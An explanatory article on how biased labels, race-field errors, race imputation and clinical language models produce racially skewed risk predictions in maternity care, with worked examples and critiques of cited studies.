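Suppose 20% of women in each of two groups have postpartum depression. Clinicians diagnose 60% of the cases in group A and 30% in group B, and never diagnose it in women who don't have it. The recorded rates are 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% in group A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% in group B. A model calibrated to these records gives women in group B half the average risk of women in group A, although depression is equally common in both.

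A cutoff can make the consequences worse. Suppose each group has 1,000 women at three levels of true risk, and a clinic calls every woman who scores above 10%.

| True risk | Women in each group | True cases in each group | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 24% | 12% |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 12% | 6% |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 6% | 3% |

The clinic calls 600 women in group A, including 160 of the 200 with depression. In group B it calls only 200 women, including 80 of the 200 with depression.

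An auditor who checks the model against the same records will find it well calibrated. Among women who score 12%, for example, 12% have a recorded diagnosis in both groups. Positive predictive value is misleading here. According to the records, 16% of calls in group A and 12% in group B reach a woman with depression, so the clinic may seem too quick to call group B. The true figures are 27% in group A and 40% in group B. The auditor could notice that the model flags a smaller share of recorded cases in group B, but might attribute this to the group's lower recorded rate.

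The example assumes that the model can distinguish the groups, either from a race field or from details such as an address. If it could not, and the groups were the same size, it would give both an average score of 9%. An auditor would conclude that the model overstated the risk in group B, where the recorded rate is 6%. Lowering that group's scores to match the records would introduce the bias into the scores.

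False positives also distort recorded rates, especially for rare outcomes such as maternal deaths, where the pregnancy checkbox is sometimes ticked by mistake. Researchers can estimate both kinds of error by comparing codes with patients' charts. *Validity of diagnostic codes used to ascertain maternal injuries during pregnancy* (Ahmed, Deria and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison at a North Carolina hospital. Of 100 women with an injury code, 71 had been injured during pregnancy. Many of the errors came from follow-up visits for older injuries. Every case was correct when the researchers counted only hospital or emergency visits with a code for an external cause, such as a fall or car accident.

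Four of the 100 women without an injury code had also been injured. Most women have no such code, so even this low error rate can mean many missed injuries. If 70 of 1,000 women had a code, these error rates would mean that the codes captured about 50 injuries and missed about 37. The study did not compare errors by race, so it cannot show whether the codes are racially biased.

### Postpartum depression

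A diagnosis of depression depends on whether someone asks a woman about her mood, whether she answers openly and whether a clinician records the result. Researchers still use these diagnoses to compare groups. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) did so with statewide hospital discharge data in *Assessing the Racial and Socioeconomic Disparities in Postpartum Depression*, but noted that poor reporting and diagnosis make cases hard to identify.

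Among New Jersey mothers on Medicaid who gave birth between 2004 and 2007, 9% of White mothers and 4% of Black mothers began treatment for depression within six months. The state required screening for depression, but Kozhimannil, Adams and Soumerai (2011), in *New Jersey's Efforts to Improve Postpartum Depression Care*, found that the requirement did not change treatment among mothers on Medicaid. They suggested that states enforce such requirements and pay clinicians for screening and follow-up.

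There is evidence that less treatment among Black women does not reflect less illness. The review *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* describes a study of 655 women in which Black women had 2.16 times White women's odds of early postpartum depressive symptoms.

A better test is to check whether women who report symptoms have a diagnosis. Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, linked a survey of new mothers in Michigan to their Medicaid claims. Among 1,216 women who reported symptoms and gave birth between 2016 and 2020, 44.5% of White women and 27.2% of Black women had a diagnosis of a mood or anxiety disorder, after weighting to represent the state's Medicaid mothers. The gap did not narrow significantly over the five years.

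The paper describes White women as more than twice as likely to receive a diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is 1.6. If these percentages were the true sensitivities and 20% of each group had a disorder, the recorded rates would be 8.9% for White women and 5.4% for Black women. A model trained on those records would estimate Black women's risk to be almost 40% lower than White women's.

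The survey is an imperfect standard because it relied on a few questions rather than a clinical interview. The study counted a diagnosis only if it appeared in one inpatient claim or two outpatient claims. A woman diagnosed at a single clinic visit would therefore count as undiagnosed, which could widen the gap if Black women had fewer visits.

Hall and colleagues also cite a study by Haight and colleagues in seven parts of the country, which found no racial difference in self-reported diagnoses. Some women may have reported their own view of their illness. Others may have heard the diagnosis from a clinician who never coded it, so a model would still have the wrong label.

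More screening does not necessarily lead to more diagnoses. In *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis*, Ryckman, Peters and colleagues (2026) examined 79,992 deliveries in an Indiana health system. Black women had 1.23 times White women's odds of being screened for depression, but 0.60 times their odds of being diagnosed with it. For Asian women, the odds ratios were 1.31 and 0.16.

Most of this screening was done around the time of delivery, and only 17% of women had a recorded screening between one week and one year after the birth, when many cases begin. The study also did not compare women with the same screening scores, so some of the difference in diagnoses could reflect a difference in illness. A Minnesota study found that Black women with high scores in pregnancy had 0.40 times White women's odds of a diagnosis, but found no such gap after birth.

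Two groups can also have similar rates of diagnosis but very different rates of illness. *Prenatal Depression and Symptom Severity by Maternal Race and Ethnicity* (Kelly-Taylor, Aghaee and colleagues, 2025) covers 258,452 pregnancies at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, which routinely gives pregnant patients a depression questionnaire. Black women were 1.03 times as likely as White women to have a depression diagnosis but 2.08 times as likely to report moderate to severe symptoms.

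If there are no false positives, the ratio of recorded rates equals the ratio of true rates multiplied by the ratio of sensitivities. The Kaiser figures would then imply that clinicians detected depression about half as often in Black women as in White women (1.03 ÷ 2.08 = 0.50). This is a rough estimate. More women had a diagnosis (15.5%) than had moderate to severe symptoms (10.9%), perhaps partly because treatment had reduced some women's symptoms.

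The Kaiser study also shows why broad racial categories can mislead. Vietnamese women were a quarter as likely as White women to have a diagnosis, although they, like every other group in the study, were more likely than White women to report moderate to severe symptoms. Among women with these symptoms, Hmong women were about twice as likely as White women to be undiagnosed, while Puerto Rican women were slightly less likely.

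Questionnaire scores, which developers could use as labels instead of diagnoses, may also be biased. According to *Computer adaptive testing strategies for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS)*, low-income Black women in cities tend to report fewer symptoms on questionnaires than other women with the same diagnosis. One reason is fear of child protective services, which receive a disproportionate number of reports about Black families.

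### Drug tests at delivery

Unequal testing can make a condition look more common among Black women, relative to White women, than it is. If staff test Black women for drugs more often, they will find a larger share of the drug use among Black women than among White women. A developer who treats a missing test as negative will then give untested women a label of 0, even those who used drugs.

In *Prevalence of Illicit-Drug or Alcohol Use During Pregnancy*, Chasnoff, Landress and Barrett (1990) tested urine from 715 women who enrolled for prenatal care in Pinellas County, Florida, whether or not anyone suspected them of substance use. The tests were positive for alcohol or drugs in 15.4% of White women and 14.1% of Black women. Over the same six months, health authorities received reports that 133 women had used drugs or alcohol during pregnancy. The rate of reports was about ten times as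 high for Black women as for White women.

Part of this gap may reflect the drugs involved. Cocaine appeared in 7.5% of Black women's tests and 1.8% of White women's, while cannabis was more common among White women. But if clinicians had reported every woman who used cocaine and nobody else, they would have reported Black women at about four times the rate of White women.

Hospitals still test pregnant Black women for drugs more often. *Association of Race With Urine Toxicology Testing Among Pregnant Patients* (Jarlenski, Shroff and colleagues, 2023) examined 37,860 deliveries in a Pennsylvania health system. Staff there asked every patient about substance use and were supposed to test those who reported it or who had a recent history of it, few prenatal visits or certain unexplained complications.

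| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at delivery | 25% | 10% |
| Positive, among those tested | 40% | 52% |
| Positive result on record, among all patients | 10.1% | 5.4% |

A model trained on these results would learn that drug use is almost twice as common among Black patients. The true rates are unknown because the hospitals did not test everyone, but a smaller share of Black patients' tests were positive, which suggests that staff tested them on weaker grounds.

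The testing rules explain some of the difference, since 21% of Black patients and 9% of White patients had a recorded history of substance use. Among patients without such a history, the adjusted chance of being tested was still 6.9% for Black patients and 4.7% for White patients. The recorded history may be biased too, if clinicians had tested or questioned Black patients more often earlier in pregnancy.

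Studies elsewhere broadly agree. *A Retrospective Cohort Study of Disparities in Urine Drug Testing* found that Black patients had about twice the odds of being tested during pregnancy but no higher odds of a positive result. It found no significant racial difference among patients tested only at delivery. *Incidence of Newborn Drug Testing and Variations by Birthing Parent Race* reports that babies of Black parents had 1.31 times the odds of being tested after adjustment. *Implementing Best Practice When Screening Birthing People for a Substance Use Disorder* cites a review of about 6,000 charts in which most of the people tested were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, but White people more often tested positive.

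A policy change at a Missouri hospital shows how much such labels depend on the rules for testing. *Racial Equity in Urine Drug Screening Policies in Labor and Delivery* (Azimi, Trammel and colleagues, 2025) compared deliveries before and after October 2022, when the hospital stopped accepting cannabis use alone, or limited prenatal care, as a reason for a urine drug test. Staff also had to select a reason when they ordered a test.

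| Share of all patients in each group | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 23.2% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Positive for cannabis only | 9.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Positive for other non-prescribed drugs | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Reported to child protective services | 11.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

Recorded cannabis use fell by more than 90% among Black patients, almost certainly because the hospital tested far fewer of them. A model trained on the earlier records would have learned mostly the effects of the old testing policy. The paper reports that the remaining gap in cannabis results was not significant, but the gap appears significant from the paper's own counts (16 of 2,095 Black patients and 3 of 2,223 White patients).

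Patients can also test positive without having misused drugs. Before the change, 220 patients tested positive for something other than cannabis. The researchers read the charts and found that prescribed drugs explained about half of these results. Some women tested positive for fentanyl because an anesthesiologist had given it to them in an epidural. A model that treats every positive result as misuse would wrongly count these women as misusing drugs.

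### When cost stands in for need

An accurate label can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known example, a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The tool was not designed for maternity care. The study's patients averaged about 51 years old, and more than a third were men.

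The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, which served as a proxy label for need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, so the tool was well calibrated for cost.

The score was badly calibrated for illness. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This was because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Possible explanations for the lower cost include difficulty reaching care, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

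Counts of chronic conditions come from diagnosis codes, which can miss illness too, so the researchers also compared test results. Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. Differences in coding are therefore unlikely to have produced the result.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real tool would have to predict.

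A more realistic test was to train new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors, who could also consider patients with lower scores, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

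According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. A label that combined cost with illness reduced one measure of the bias by 86%.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the cost tool as its example of label bias and advises developers to ask whether the outcome they predict is a good proxy for patients' needs. In maternity care, hospital readmission could be a poor proxy for illness after birth. A woman with dangerously high blood pressure may not return to the hospital because she has no transport or childcare, and she would then get the same label as a healthy woman.

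### Errors in the race field

An audit by race also needs an accurate race field. Florida hospitals must report each patient's race to the state, but they collect it in different ways. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* (Reid, Obure and colleagues, 2023) compared these hospital records with birth certificates for 727,079 births from 2016 to 2019. Mothers report their own race on birth certificates.

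The table compares the hospital records against the birth certificates. Its last two columns give the risk of severe maternal morbidity (SMM) relative to White women.

| Group | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | SMM ratio, hospital race | SMM ratio, birth certificate race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90.7% | 89.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Black | 91.8% | 95.7% | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| Hispanic | 80.8% | 91.0% | 1.18 | 1.19 |
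| Asian or Pacific Islander | 57.3% | 85.4% | 1.29 | 1.35 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 28.2% | 25.2% | 1.77 | 1.00 |

The gap in complications between Black and White women was almost identical whether race came from hospital records or birth certificates, so errors in the race field did not create it. For American Indian and Alaska Native women, the hospital classifications were mostly wrong. Hospitals recorded 30.3% of these women as Asian or Pacific Islander, a larger share than they classified correctly. About three-quarters of the women whom hospitals listed as American Indian or Alaska Native were in another group according to birth certificates.

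These women's risk appeared 77% higher than White women's in the hospital data but no different in the birth certificates. The paper's discussion says in one place that the hospital data underestimated their risk, but its figures show the opposite. Neither estimate is reliable, because the hospital data included only 20 cases and the birth certificates only 10.

An accurate statewide total can hide errors at individual hospitals. The median hospital correctly recorded 73.6% of Hispanic women as Hispanic, but a quarter of hospitals did so for less than 57.7%. A hospital that uses its own race field to audit a model could therefore get a wrong answer even if the state's figures are sound.

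The study probably understates the problem because it left out 13,743 births to women who reported more than one race, for whom the hospital form had no category.

The most useful race field depends on the research question. Self-reported race is the better standard for measuring a group's health. But if a woman identifies as American Indian and a clerk records her as White, the entry may reflect how the staff saw her, which could be relevant to a study of how they treated her.

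### Estimating race from names and addresses

Hulchafo and colleagues used imputation, or estimation from other data, for the 45% of women in their study of birth notes whose race was missing. A common method starts with census data on the racial makeup of people with each surname, then adjusts for where the woman lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of this product over all races

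Here P(race | surname) is the share of people with the surname who belong to a racial group, and P(area | race) is the share of that group's national population that lives in the area.

Suppose 40% of people with a woman's surname are Black and 60% are White. Her neighborhood is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 of every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 20 = 8 for Black and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for White, so the estimated chance that she is Black is 8 ÷ (8 + 3), or 73%. If the two neighborhood figures were reversed, the estimate would be 14%.

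Estimating a woman's race from her surname and neighborhood assumes that the two are unrelated among people of the same race. The method can work well for groups with distinctive surnames or in highly segregated cities. It works poorly for many American Indian women, whose surnames are often common in other groups, and it can fail when a woman takes her husband's name.

If researchers assign each woman to her most likely group, random errors will usually make a racial gap look smaller. Suppose 50% of Black women and 40% of White women have stigmatizing language in their notes. If 20% of the women classified as Black are actually White, and 5% of those classified as White are actually Black, the measured rates will be 48% and 40.5%, and the gap will shrink from 10 percentage points to 7.5.

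But the errors are unlikely to be random. The method tends to classify Black women in mostly White neighborhoods as White, so the women it classifies as Black will live in more segregated areas than Black women generally. They may also be poorer and use different hospitals. Differences between neighborhoods or hospitals could then account for part of a gap between the estimated groups and make the effect of race look larger than it is. Imputation could therefore have made the gap in stigmatizing language in the notes study look either too small or too large.

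Researchers can keep each woman's probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning her to one. This preserves some of the uncertainty but does not remove the link with neighborhood. Leaving out women whose race is missing would avoid imputation errors but could exclude some groups more than others, for instance if clerks often skip the question when a woman arrives in an emergency.

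## How language models learn bias from notes and labels

Developers usually build a clinical text model by pretraining it on a large body of text, fine-tuning it to predict a label, and choosing a threshold above which a score leads to action. Bias can enter at any of these steps. The best-known experiments used intensive care records, where most patients are older adults or newborns, so they show what could happen in maternity care but not how often it does.

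### Pretraining on notes

In pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden words. Its average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often clinicians use each word in that context.

Suppose that in sentences about whether a patient takes her medicine, clinicians write that she "claims" to take it 4% of the time for Black patients and 2% of the time for White patients. If the rest of the note contains clues to her race, the model can lower its penalty by giving "claims" a probability of 4% for one group and 2% for the other, even without a race field. Without any clues, and with equal numbers of sentences about each group, its best probability is 3% for everyone.

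In *Hurtful Words* (2020), Zhang, Lu and colleagues were among the first to look for such associations in a clinical model. Their models were far smaller than today's, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They took SciBERT, a public language model trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on notes from MIMIC-III. This public database covers about 46,000 adults and newborns in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012.

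The paper's most striking example is a sentence adapted from a real note, about a patient who "became belligerent and violent". SciBERT completed it with "sent to hospital" when the sentence described the patient as white or Caucasian, and with "sent to prison" when it described the patient as black, African or African American. This was a single sentence, and the researchers tested SciBERT before training it on hospital notes, so the example shows a racial association in a model trained on scientific papers, not one learned from clinicians.

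The systematic part of the test measured gender, not race. The researchers wrote thousands of sentences such as "this is a 50 yo [GEND] with a hx of heroin addiction" and calculated a score for male and female words in the gap:

score = log(probability of the word when the sentence names the condition ÷ its probability when the condition is hidden)

A positive score means that naming the condition makes the word more likely. SciBERT's scores for male and female words differed significantly for two of eight topics before training on the hospital notes and for seven afterward. For high blood pressure, the score for male words rose from 0.41 to 0.44, while the score for female words fell from 0.44 to −0.40.

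Zhang and colleagues explain this as a shift toward the gender that appears more often in the notes, but that is only part of the answer. Men made up 56% of the patients whose discharge notes mentioned high blood pressure, but also about 56% of all patients, so the condition was no more typical of men than of women. For mental illness, women were a slight majority, yet the model still favored male words. A model can apparently learn an association that is stronger than the one in its training data, or the opposite of it.

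Later work also concentrated on gender. *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) found gender bias in two clinical models, including some associations that conflict with the medical literature. The bias was larger in the older type of model, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

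### Fine-tuning on a label

Fine-tuning can add bias even if pretraining added none, because the model learns any errors in the labels, as in the earlier postpartum depression example.

Even with accurate labels, a model can fit a smaller group poorly. The total penalty is a sum over all patients, so a group that makes up a tenth of the data has little influence on it. If a symptom predicts illness differently in that group, the model will mostly fit the majority's pattern.

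Missing measurements can also bias the scores. *Racial Disparities and the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Maternal Mortality* (2026), a literature review, gives the example of a model that uses high blood pressure to predict hemorrhage after birth. If Black women have fewer prenatal visits and blood pressure checks, the model would underestimate their risk because it lacks the readings that would have raised their scores.

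Zhang and colleagues tested their model on 57 prediction tasks, such as identifying kidney disease or predicting death in the hospital. For each task, they trained a small neural network to predict the label from the model's vectors and the patient's age and severity scores. The table shows how many tasks had a statistically significant gap in sensitivity, and how many of those gaps favored the group. The last column is corrected for the number of tests.

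| Group | Tasks with a significant gap | Gaps in the group's favor | Significant gaps after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Black | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Asian | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The evidence of lower sensitivity is fairly good for Hispanic patients and weak for Black patients. With 57 tests, chance would produce about three significant gaps. The method also compares each group with whichever other group differs from it most, which makes large gaps more likely. Two gaps remained for Black patients after correction, both against them, but two tasks out of 57 do not establish a general pattern.

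The corrected figures need some caution too. This kind of correction should never increase the number of significant results, but the number for patients on Medicare rose from 33 to 35. The labels were billing codes, which the researchers treated as correct, so the tests could not detect errors in the diagnoses.

### Choosing a threshold

Developers often apply one threshold to everyone. As in the depression example, the model will then miss more cases in a group whose scores are too low, but also raise fewer false alarms there. The results for Hispanic patients in the Boston data fit this pattern. Besides having lower sensitivity for them in the seven tasks, the model was significantly less likely in 20 tasks to flag Hispanic patients who did not have the condition. Zhang and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best F1 score across all patients, about 80% of whom were White.

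Adjusting a model's scores before choosing a threshold can widen gaps between groups. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* describes a model adjusted with Platt scaling, which applies the same curve to every score. This improved calibration overall but made it differ more between groups. The groups were defined by sex and living conditions, not race, but the same could happen with any group whose scores need a different adjustment from the majority's.

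### Recovering race from redacted notes

*Write It Like You See It* (Adam, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether developers can avoid these problems by deleting race from the notes. The study used nursing notes on 28,032 Black and White patients from MIMIC-III, a Boston hospital database, and 29,807 from Columbia University Medical Center in New York. Black patients made up 10% of the Boston group and 20% of the New York group.

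The researchers deleted the words "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". In the New York notes, they also deleted area codes and the names of places and hospitals that could indicate race, such as Harlem and Brooklyn. They then trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race from the remaining text. They did this with ten random splits of the patients, each with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

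The best model combined logistic regression with XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Both used only the number of times each word appeared across all of a patient's notes. The combined model reached an area under the curve of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York (guessing would give 0.5). For newborns in intensive care, the values were 0.81 and 0.71.

Some of the clues were close to explicit descriptions of race. The strongest predictor of Black race in Boston was "mongolian", almost certainly from "Mongolian spot", a birthmark more common in babies with darker skin. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted White race. "Russian" and "kosher" also predicted White race, while "Baptist" and "Bible" predicted Black race in New York. A stricter redaction could have removed these words.

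Removing skin-related words and other strong predictors did not remove the whole signal. Without the common skin-related words, the area under the curve in Boston fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Without the 25 strongest predictors for each race, it was still 0.73. The remaining clues include illnesses that are more common among Black patients, such as asthma, and differences in what nurses choose to write. For example, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women.

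The words about skin may also reflect a gap in care. Redness and bruising are harder to see on dark skin, so nurses may miss them. A model that relied on such words to detect infected cesarean wounds could then miss more infections in Black women. This is an inference from a study of intensive care that did not cover maternity wards.

In one example, the researchers took a sentence about a mother visiting during a nurse's shift, from a note that SciBERT had correctly classified as being about a Black patient. When they added "Loving and caring, independent with cares" from a White patient's note, the prediction changed to White. They report that this happened in several instances but do not say how often, so it is better read as an illustration than a measured effect.

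### What the doctors' guesses show

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess race from ten redacted Boston notes, five about Black patients and five about White patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. Those who said they had "some idea" were right only 40% of the time. The physicians identified 70% of the White patients correctly but 37% of the Black patients, probably because they guessed "White" when unsure.

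The experiment does not support a direct comparison between models and human experts, although the paper concludes that models can identify race from these notes and experts cannot. The researchers chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four that it had classified incorrectly and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model itself would have scored about 50% on these ten notes. The models based on word counts also used all of a patient's notes, an average of 24 per patient in Boston, while the physicians judged one note at a time.

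The finding still matters for oversight because a doctor who checks a redacted note is unlikely to notice that the word "reddened" or "husband" could lead a model to treat the patient as White.

### A simulation of biased treatment

A model's ability to predict race does no harm by itself. To test whether a model would use the information about race hidden in notes, Adam and colleagues combined real notes with invented treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from the Boston data and randomly labeled half of each group as having a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain.

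The researchers then assigned treatment to patients with the condition, but less often if they were Black. With a bias of 10 percentage points, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received it. They repeated the experiment with biases of up to 50 points. Finally, they trained a logistic regression on four-fifths of the patients to predict who was treated:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c × condition + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

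Here condition is 1 for patients who had it and 0 for the rest, and each x is the number of times one word appeared in the patient's notes. With 54,432 words, the model had far more weights (the w's) than patients. To keep the weights small, the researchers used an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ² to the usual penalty.

The design isolates the effect of race well. Because the researchers assigned the condition at random, the words contained no information about who needed treatment. Apart from chance patterns, the words could improve the predictions only as clues to race.

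The model was significantly less likely to recommend treatment for Black patients, even though the notes did not mention race. Across 100 simulations, a 10-point bias in the training data produced an average gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point bias produced an average gap of nearly 10.

About a third of the bias therefore passed into the model. The paper correctly presents this as evidence that models perpetuate bias, but the model's gap was also smaller than the gap in the original decisions. Replacing those decisions with the model's would have narrowed the gap. If doctors had kept their own bias and followed the model too, Black patients would have faced both gaps.

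The effect may be a different size in a real hospital, where notes contain information about how ill a patient is. That information could weaken or strengthen the influence of the racial clues. The simulation also used equal numbers of Black and White patients, which neither hospital had. The researchers did not train a comparison model on unredacted notes, so the experiment does not show how much of the bias the redaction removed.

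### When a model shrinks or enlarges a gap

A simplified version of the simulation shows why the gap shrank and how it could have grown. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the clues in the notes point to the correct race for 80% of patients in each group. Doctors treated 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients.

Among eligible patients whose notes point to "Black", 80% are Black and 20% are White, so a well-calibrated model gives them a score of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 80% = 72%. Those whose notes point to "White" get 78%. The average score is then 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 78% = 73.2% for Black patients and 76.8% for White patients. The gap is 3.6 points, close to the result of the simulation. In general:

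gap in average scores = gap in the training data × (average inferred probability of being Black among Black patients − the same average among White patients)

The last part is 1 if the notes identify race perfectly and 0 if they contain no clues. In this example it is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The average gap shrinks because the model makes mistakes about race. These mistakes also lower the scores of some White patients whose notes resemble those of Black patients.

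A threshold changes the result completely, as the table shows for the same scores.

| How patients get treatment | Black patients treated | White patients treated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' original decisions | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| In proportion to the model's score | 73.2% | 76.8% | 3.6 |
| Everyone with a score above 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Everyone with a score above 75% | 20% | 80% | 60 |

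The model's small preference for White patients has no effect at a threshold of 50%, because every eligible patient qualifies. If the threshold is 75%, that preference determines who gets treated, and a 10-point bias in scores becomes a 60-point gap in treatment. Real scores vary more than in this example, so the increase would usually be smaller. But a hospital that can treat only the highest-scoring patients faces a similar problem, and the average gap in scores is a poor guide to the gap in treatment.

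Deleting race also leaves the biased decisions in the labels, so any remaining clue to race still helps the model predict them. Zhang and colleagues tried a stronger method on gender, training their model to keep a second network from predicting the patient's gender from its vectors. A new network trained afterwards could still predict it, with an area under the curve of 0.87, compared with 0.92 without the method. The number of tasks with a significant gap in sensitivity between men and women fell only from 13 to 9.

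Removing race can sometimes make accuracy less equal. *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk*, a paper on placement outside the home, reports that the simplest model was significantly less accurate for Black children than for White children when it left out race. When race was included, the gap was no longer significant. However, the gaps were similar in size (0.031 and 0.023), so this is only weak evidence that removing race made accuracy less equal.

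### Models trained on maternity records

Neither the Boston nor the New York data can substitute for data from maternity wards. Only about one in nine patients in Adam and colleagues' study was aged 18 to 44, and that group includes men. Evidence from maternity care comes instead from studies in which researchers build a model to predict one complication and sometimes compare its results by race. Most of these models use diagnoses, test results and other structured data instead of notes.

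The choice of label seems to matter most in postpartum depression. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier models, trained on diagnosis codes and prescriptions, that predicted a higher risk for White women than for Black women even after an attempt to correct them. Wong and colleagues instead trained models to predict whether a woman would screen positive for depression in the days after birth, using records of 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that routinely screened everyone.

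The gap reversed from that in earlier models. The models flagged on average a 23.8 percentage point higher share of women in racial and ethnic minority groups than of White women, and the share of positive screens they missed was 18.4 points lower. The comparison with earlier models doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the patients and inputs also differed. The reversal is consistent with the evidence that clinicians underdiagnose depression in Black women.

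But the models probably flagged too many women in minority groups relative to White women. Their odds of screening positive were 1.47 times those of White women on one questionnaire and 1.38 times on the other. An odds ratio of 1.47 means a gap of at most 10 percentage points, so the gap in flags was more than twice the gap in positive screens. Race was one of the inputs, and the models were not very accurate (area under the curve 0.60 to 0.64). The threshold for flagging women seems to have enlarged a real but modest difference.

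Whether that is a problem depends on how staff use the flag. Offering a few more women a depression questionnaire does little harm, but a flag could do a lot of harm if staff read it as doubt about a woman's fitness as a mother. When the researchers weighted the training examples to balance the groups, the gap in flags fell to 2.2 points, with a small loss of accuracy.

A Chicago study by Huang and colleagues also predicted screening results, and its models showed the more familiar pattern of lower accuracy for Black and Latina women, although these women made up most of the patients. Having plenty of data about a group evidently does not guarantee equal accuracy. Wong and colleagues object that Huang's measure, the area under the curve, combines missed cases with false alarms, whereas the known problem in depression is missed cases.

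The largest study of preeclampsia prediction with results by race is *Development and validation of an interpretable longitudinal preeclampsia risk prediction* (Eberhard, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It used data from 101,357 pregnancies at three New England hospitals and built models for eight points in pregnancy. The models' sensitivity did not differ significantly between White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, or between patients with public and private insurance.

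The label was also better than usual. The researchers found that only 69.1% of patients with a preeclampsia code had the condition, because hospitals may assign the code while they are still investigating. They therefore checked patients' charts to develop a definition that combined blood pressure readings, laboratory results and codes. This definition found 88.5% of the confirmed cases, though it would still miss a woman whose blood pressure nobody measured.

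A result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a moderate gap. In the test data for week 14 of pregnancy, about 1,080 patients developed preeclampsia, of whom roughly 200 would have been Black, so the study could easily have missed a difference in sensitivity of less than about 7 percentage points. The models were also much less accurate on data from other hospitals, where the area under the curve was 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 in New England.

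### Maternity models that read notes

Researchers know far less about models that use the text of maternity notes. Clapp, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes*, trained a model on the admission notes of 15,760 women in Boston to predict severe maternal morbidity (SMM), including transfusions. The model used counts of single words, much like the one in the treatment simulation. It performed about as well as a risk score that nurses calculated by hand. It found 28.7% of SMM cases, and 19.4% of the women it flagged had SMM.

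The article reports no results by race, and the test data probably included too few Black women with severe complications to give precise ones. Of the 4,034 women in the test data, 435 were Black. Across all races, 115 women had a severe complication. If Black women's rate was twice that of the others, about 22 of those 115 women were Black. A sensitivity estimate based on 22 cases has a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points either way.

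Scroggins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Signs and Symptoms of Hypertensive Disorders in Pregnancy from Clinical Notes*, searched clinical notes for illness that the codes may have missed. They trained several models to find signs such as high blood pressure, headache and protein in the urine. The best model, XGBoost, had an average F1 score of 0.75, and they applied it to 83,003 notes on 17,775 women who gave birth at two northeastern hospitals. ClinicalBERT scored 0.64, perhaps because the team had only 500 labeled notes for training.

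Among women who had no code for gestational hypertension, preeclampsia or eclampsia, the model found high blood pressure together with at least one other sign in 12.8% of Black women, 12.0% of Hispanic women, 11.4% of Asian and Pacific Islander women and 9.4% of White women. Black and White women both had a median of four notes, so a difference in the amount of text is less likely to explain the gap between them here than in the studies of stigmatizing language.

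If some of these women had an undiagnosed disorder, a model trained on the codes would treat them as healthy, and this would happen more often to Black women. But the signs can have other causes. A headache may come from lack of sleep, and pain can raise blood pressure. The team also took all 500 of its training notes from women with a diagnosis and did not report its model's accuracy by race, so some of the difference could come from that model's errors.

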